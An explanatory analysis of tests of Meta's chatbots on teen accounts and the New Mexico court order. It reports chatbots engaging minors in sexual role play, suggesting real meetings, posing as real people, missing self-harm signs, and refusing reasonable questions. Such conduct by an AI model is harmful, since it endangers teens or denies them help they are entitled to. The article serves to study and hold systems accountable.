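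Some of the characters went further and raised the subject themselves. The reporters tested user-made characters that Meta had approved and recommended as popular, and the vast majority would take part in sexual scenarios with adults. A few with overtly sexual personas steered the conversation towards sex from the start. Another character used a reporter's location to suggest meeting at a real café nearby. A chatbot that starts such a conversation is a danger to teens who weren't looking for one, so this is the article's best evidence that characters are riskier than the assistant. But these characters came from the most sexualised part of the catalogue, and the examples mostly involve adults.

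The Journal also reported, citing employees and internal documents, that in late 2024 Zuckerberg approved barring registered teen accounts from user-made characters, after first vetoing a plan to keep "companionship" bots for older teens. A Meta spokesman denied that Zuckerberg had resisted safeguards. The assistant, which was the product that failed on the 13-year-olds' accounts, stayed open to everyone aged 13 and over. Meta had therefore chosen a rough version of its January 2026 division more than a year earlier.

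It isn't clear when that earlier block took effect, though 404 Media found one on AI Studio in April 2025.

Meta called the testing manipulative and unrepresentative, and a spokesman described the scenario as "so manufactured that it's not just fringe, it's hypothetical". Meta had a point about frequency, because hundreds of deliberate attempts can't show how often an ordinary 14-year-old would get such a reply. But they do show what Meta's safeguards failed to stop when someone deliberately tried to get one, as teenagers do.

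For accounts registered to teens, Meta made a separate version of the assistant that refused to go beyond kissing. This ended the sexual role play Meta had been allowing but apparently left some romantic role play. In later test conversations, the assistant still often engaged in role play with users who said they were underage, presumably on accounts registered to adults. A teen who had registered as an adult with a false birthday would have used the same version.

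### The rules behind the replies

In August 2025 Reuters reported on internal Meta documents suggesting that Meta's rules had permitted some of its chatbots' bad answers, rather than a safeguard failing. According to a later Reuters story carried by KSL NewsRadio, the rules allowed the chatbots to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual".

*Your Teen's AI Buddy Can Be a Danger* (Sultan, 2026) reports that the rules also let the chatbots generate false medical information and help users argue that Black people are less intelligent than white people. Meta called the passage about children an error and said it had fixed the problems.

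This was a report on written policy, so it has no test accounts, conversations or failure rate. It also gives no reason to think that Meta held the assistant to a higher standard than the characters, since the accounts of the rules refer to Meta's chatbots in general. But the rules do affect how to read any test that counts breaches of Meta's policies, because a chatbot that flirts with a child would pass such a test if the policy allows it.

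### Common Sense Media's assessments

Common Sense Media tested a wider range of dangers than the Journal. Its tests, run with Stanford Medicine's Brainstorm mental health laboratory, used accounts modelled on teenagers and covered self-harm, eating disorders, sexual content, dangerous advice and mental health crises. Robbie Torney, who runs the group's AI programmes, described the tests to a US Senate committee in September 2025 (Torney, 2025, *Testimony of Robbie Torney*).

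In its assessment *Meta AI*, Common Sense Media rated the service "unacceptable" in both its "assistant" and "companion" modes. The assessment covered Meta's chatbots on Instagram, WhatsApp, Facebook and the separate Meta AI app. Testers counted it as a failure when a chatbot missed signs of a crisis, joined in with something harmful or refused a teen's reasonable request for help.

The group gave both modes the same rating, so the ratings don't show which was safer. The assessment doesn't include the number of conversations or a failure rate for either mode. The examples are more informative because the group attributed some of them specifically to companions.

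| What testers saw on teen accounts | Chatbot named in the assessment |
|---|---|
| No crisis resources after a user disclosed self-harm | Meta AI |
| Dwelling on harmful details in its memory of a user | Meta AI |
| Refusing reasonable questions about friendships and growing up | Meta AI |
| Weight-loss advice to a user who was already dangerously thin | A companion |
| Role play about drug use | Both, and companions sometimes started it |
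| Claiming to be a real person with a family and a school | Companions |
| Sending sexualised pictures of themselves | Companions |

This is the closest thing to a side-by-side comparison, but the group used "Meta AI" for both the assistant and the whole service, so some of the first three failures may have happened with characters. The pattern is still plausible, because an assistant without an invented life is unlikely to tell a teenager that it saw her in the school hallway, but it can miss a cry for help just as a character can.

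The companions included Meta's own "Big sis Billie" and "Older bro Zach", so a ban on user-made characters wouldn't have removed all of them. The testers found the service much better at filtering sexual content on teen accounts than before the fixes, though it still let some explicit role play through. They also found that it was sometimes supportive of teens with questions about sexual orientation or gender.

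Common Sense Media asked Meta to remove all of Meta AI, not just the companions, for users under 18 until the company had rebuilt its safety systems. The assessment includes no reply from Meta.

On 20 November 2025, two months before the pause, Common Sense Media (2025) published another assessment of four general-purpose chatbots: ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI. The full report, *AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* (2025), found that they handled explicit talk of suicide and self-harm better than before. The group still rated all four unacceptable for mental health support because they consistently missed signs of the mental health conditions that affect about a fifth of young people.

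That result is some evidence that Meta's assistant had improved on the most obvious cases. It also suggests that the assistant's remaining weakness was common to leading assistants. It can't show whether the assistant was safer than Meta's characters, because the comparison was with other companies' products.

### Meta's own test results

Damon McCoy, a professor at New York University, was an expert witness for New Mexico in its lawsuit against Meta. NYU Tandon's *Meta Largely Fails to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots* reports that McCoy cited Meta's internal tests, in which its chatbots violated the company's content policies up to 67% of the time.

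"Up to" means that 67% was the highest failure rate, so the rates for other subjects or versions were lower. The figure is for Meta's "AI chatbots", which could mean the assistant, the characters or both.

The public may also never have used the version that Meta tested. Companies often try to break a chatbot before they release it, and they may hold it back because of a very poor score. Such tests are full of prompts designed to cause trouble, so the 67% figure doesn't measure how often ordinary teenagers' conversations went wrong.

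The figure might also be too low. If Meta scored the chatbots against its old rules on romantic conversations, it counted some replies that would horrify a parent as passes.

The number is therefore good evidence that Meta knew its safeguards could fail often under pressure, but it doesn't indicate that the assistant was safer than the characters.

### What a fair comparison would need

To find out whether the assistant was safer than the characters, a tester would have to send both the same opening messages and follow-up questions, using new accounts registered to the same age. All the tests should run within a few days, to reduce the chance that Meta changes a filter partway through. Chatbots give different answers to the same message, so each script would need many repeats. The people scoring the replies should not know which product each one came from.

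If the characters failed in 10% of conversations and the assistant in 5%, a tester would need about 435 conversations with each product to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual standard of statistical significance. The Journal's hundreds of conversations would have been about the right scale for one question, but the reporters spread them over many scenarios, several months and users of different ages.

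| Test | Products | Accounts | Conversations | Separate failure rates? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Wall Street Journal, from January 2025 | Both | Various ages, including 13 | Hundreds | No |
| Common Sense Media, *Meta AI*, 2025 | Both | Modelled on teens | Not given | No |
| Internal Meta tests cited by McCoy | "AI chatbots" | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |

Neither outside test meets these conditions, and there is no sign that anyone else has published one that does.

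A good comparison would also include some scripts in which the tester says nothing provocative, to see which product raises risky subjects unprompted. It should include reasonable requests for help, because a chatbot can score very well on sexual content by refusing to discuss anything personal. And it should run for weeks, since attachment wouldn't show up in a ten-minute test.

The result could depend on which characters were tested. The 2025 tests covered companions like Older bro Zach and, in the Journal's case, much more sexualised ones. Neither group set out to test the approved list of sports, hobby and education characters that the pause removed. A football character from that list was quite possibly safer than the assistant, which would talk to a teen about almost anything.

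The pause has made it nearly impossible for outsiders to compare the assistant's safety with that of the characters. They can still test the assistant on a teen's account, but that account no longer has any characters. On an adult account, they would be testing the adult version of the assistant. Meta could run the comparison internally, and outsiders could do it if the new characters ever reach teens.

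It is unclear whether any outside group has tested the assistant on teen accounts since January 2026. In Meta's *Alerting Parents if Teens Show Signs of Distress* (2026), a psychologist praises the company's own clinical review for examining follow-up and the wider conversation as well as the first response. This method is better than checking single replies, but without published results the review can't replace an independent test.

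### The verdict and the judgment in New Mexico

In one of the two parts of New Mexico's case against Meta, a jury considered from 2 February to 24 March 2026 whether the company had misled people about its platforms in breach of the state's Unfair Practices Act. It found 75,000 violations and set the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each, a total of $375 million. To count the violations, jurors had to estimate how many people under 18 in the state used a platform because Meta hadn't properly informed them of its risks, or would have stayed away if it had. The jury didn't rule on whether the assistant or the characters were safe.

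Judge Biedscheid heard the second part without a jury in May, to decide whether Meta had created a public nuisance, a legal term for something that harms the health or safety of a whole community. On 6 August, New Mexico's First Judicial District Court found that it had and ordered the company to pay $567 million into a fund to deal with the damage. Most of that, $420 million, is for treatment.

Little of the judgment concerns chatbots. In paragraph 33, the court found that harmful engagement on Meta's platforms included sexualised interactions with its chatbots. It relied on Brian Levine, an expert on online child exploitation, who testified that adults and adolescents could misuse the chatbots in this way and explained the dangers for users under 18. The paragraph gives no failure rates and doesn't distinguish the assistant from the characters.

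In paragraphs 157 and 158, Judge Biedscheid addressed Meta's defence. The company had spent much of the trial explaining how adolescents get around its age checks and other safety tools, but the judge wrote that it "expressed exasperated surprise" that people weren't using its chatbots as intended. Biedscheid thought it "not only foreseeable but reasonably expected" that adolescents and others would use chatbots maliciously or mischievously.

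That reasoning also makes it hard for Meta to dismiss the determined teenager in the Journal's tests as hypothetical, because Meta is telling a court how determined teenagers are.

Under the order in paragraph 159, Meta must "prohibit and prevent" New Mexico users under 18 from having romantic or sexualised interactions with its "artificial intelligence chatbots". It must also stop adults in the state from using a chatbot to simulate or discuss such an interaction with someone under 18. Both requirements apply to chatbots in general, so Meta can't comply by removing the characters and leaving the assistant as it was.

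### A rule about behaviour and a rule about products

Meta's pause and the New Mexico order overlap less than one might expect. The pause bars teens from one kind of chatbot, whatever that chatbot does, while the order bars one kind of conversation on any chatbot.

| Situation | Meta's pause | New Mexico's order |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant plays a teen's romantic partner | Allows | Forbids |
| A character talks to a teen about football | Forbids | Allows |
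| A character pretends to attend a teen's school, with no romance | Forbids | Allows |
| The assistant misses signs that a teen is hurting herself | No effect | No effect |
| An adult has a character pose as a minor for romantic role play | No effect | Forbids |

The product rule is useful against dangers nobody has thought of yet. If characters turn out to harm teens in some subtle way, teens who can't open them are already safe from it. The rule also covers harms that are hard to define, such as a chatbot making a lonely child feel it is her only friend.

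The pause does not address the assistant, which testers found doing most of the things that worried people about characters. It also removes harmless characters along with harmful ones. A company can weaken a rule that applies to a particular product by giving a similar chatbot a new name.

A behaviour rule is harder to avoid by relabelling a feature. Unlike the pause, it would apply when a teenager tells the assistant to act as her boyfriend. But it covers only the behaviour the judge thought to ban. Most of the behaviour in Common Sense Media's examples, including the missed crises, the drug role play and the false claims to be human, could continue without breaking this order.

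The words "romantic or sexualized" will also cause disputes, because the chatbot section of the judgment doesn't define them. Meta should be able to let a 15-year-old ask how to tell a classmate she likes him, since she is discussing romance with the chatbot rather than having one with it. A cautious company might block the question anyway, because the order doesn't penalize blocking too much. Common Sense Media had already found in 2025 that the chatbots refused reasonable questions of this kind.

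A product rule is quicker to check than a behaviour rule. Someone with a teen's account can look for a character and know within minutes whether the block works on that account. Checking a behaviour rule takes many conversations, and even a good result leaves some doubt.

New Mexico had 195,453 Instagram users aged 13 to 17 in March 2024, according to evidence at the trial. Suppose, for illustration, that half of them talk to the assistant ten times a month and it breaks the rule once in every 10,000 conversations. Even that low rate would produce almost 100 violations a month. A tester who held 500 conversations would most likely find none.

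The order doesn't set an acceptable failure rate. Read literally, "prevent" allows no failures, and no one knows how to guarantee that with a language model that writes a new reply each time. A court would probably look at whether Meta had taken serious measures, but the judgment doesn't provide a test for that.

Both rules also depend on knowing who is a teenager. The wording of the chatbot order may help New Mexico, because it refers simply to users under 18, while Biedscheid's notification order covered "known or estimated accounts" of users under 18. The state could argue that the chatbot order protects a 15-year-old whom Meta mistakes for an adult, though Meta would surely reply that it can't restrict a teen it hasn't identified.

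New Mexico asked for an independent child safety monitor, but Judge Biedscheid refused because the state's proposal was too vague about what the monitor would measure. If Meta breaks the order, the state can go back to court, and the judge may appoint a monitor for a particular requirement that keeps causing disputes. In the meantime, New Mexico's justice department can ask another agency or outside body to check compliance. If that body tested the chatbots regularly, the results could fill much of the gap in the evidence since the pause.

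### The order's limits and Meta's appeal

Like the orders on age, the chatbot order covers only Facebook and Instagram in New Mexico and lasts five years. The judge left out WhatsApp on the grounds that it doesn't recommend posts or strangers to teenagers. That is a reasonable way to decide which apps need protections against predators who find children through recommendations, but it has little to do with chatbots, because a teen can talk to the assistant on WhatsApp without a recommendation. The separate Meta AI app also seems to be outside the order.

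The five-year period stops running during an appeal if Meta posts a bond, a financial guarantee that it will pay if it loses. An appeal could therefore delay the protections for a long time without using up any of that period. Huamani and Schuettler (2026) reported in *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta* that Meta had no deadline for introducing the measures and had said it would appeal. In its statement on the ruling, the company said it remained "confident in our record of protecting teens online".

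Torrez, the state's attorney general, expected the appeal to take "months, if not years", according to KANW (2026). He planned to ask Biedscheid to make Meta pay the money while the two sides kept fighting over the other changes. There is no sign of a ruling on the appeal as of early December 2026, and it isn't clear whether Meta has posted the bond.

Free speech may be an issue on appeal. Biedscheid refused to regulate infinite scrolling and recommendation algorithms partly because that might violate the First Amendment or Section 230, the federal law that shields websites from liability for what their users post. The three paragraphs on chatbots don't discuss either law. Section 230 looks like a weak defence for replies that Meta's own software generates, but Meta could argue that an order about what a chatbot may discuss restricts speech. The ban on adults discussing certain scenarios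 with a chatbot seems more vulnerable to that argument than the protection for minors.
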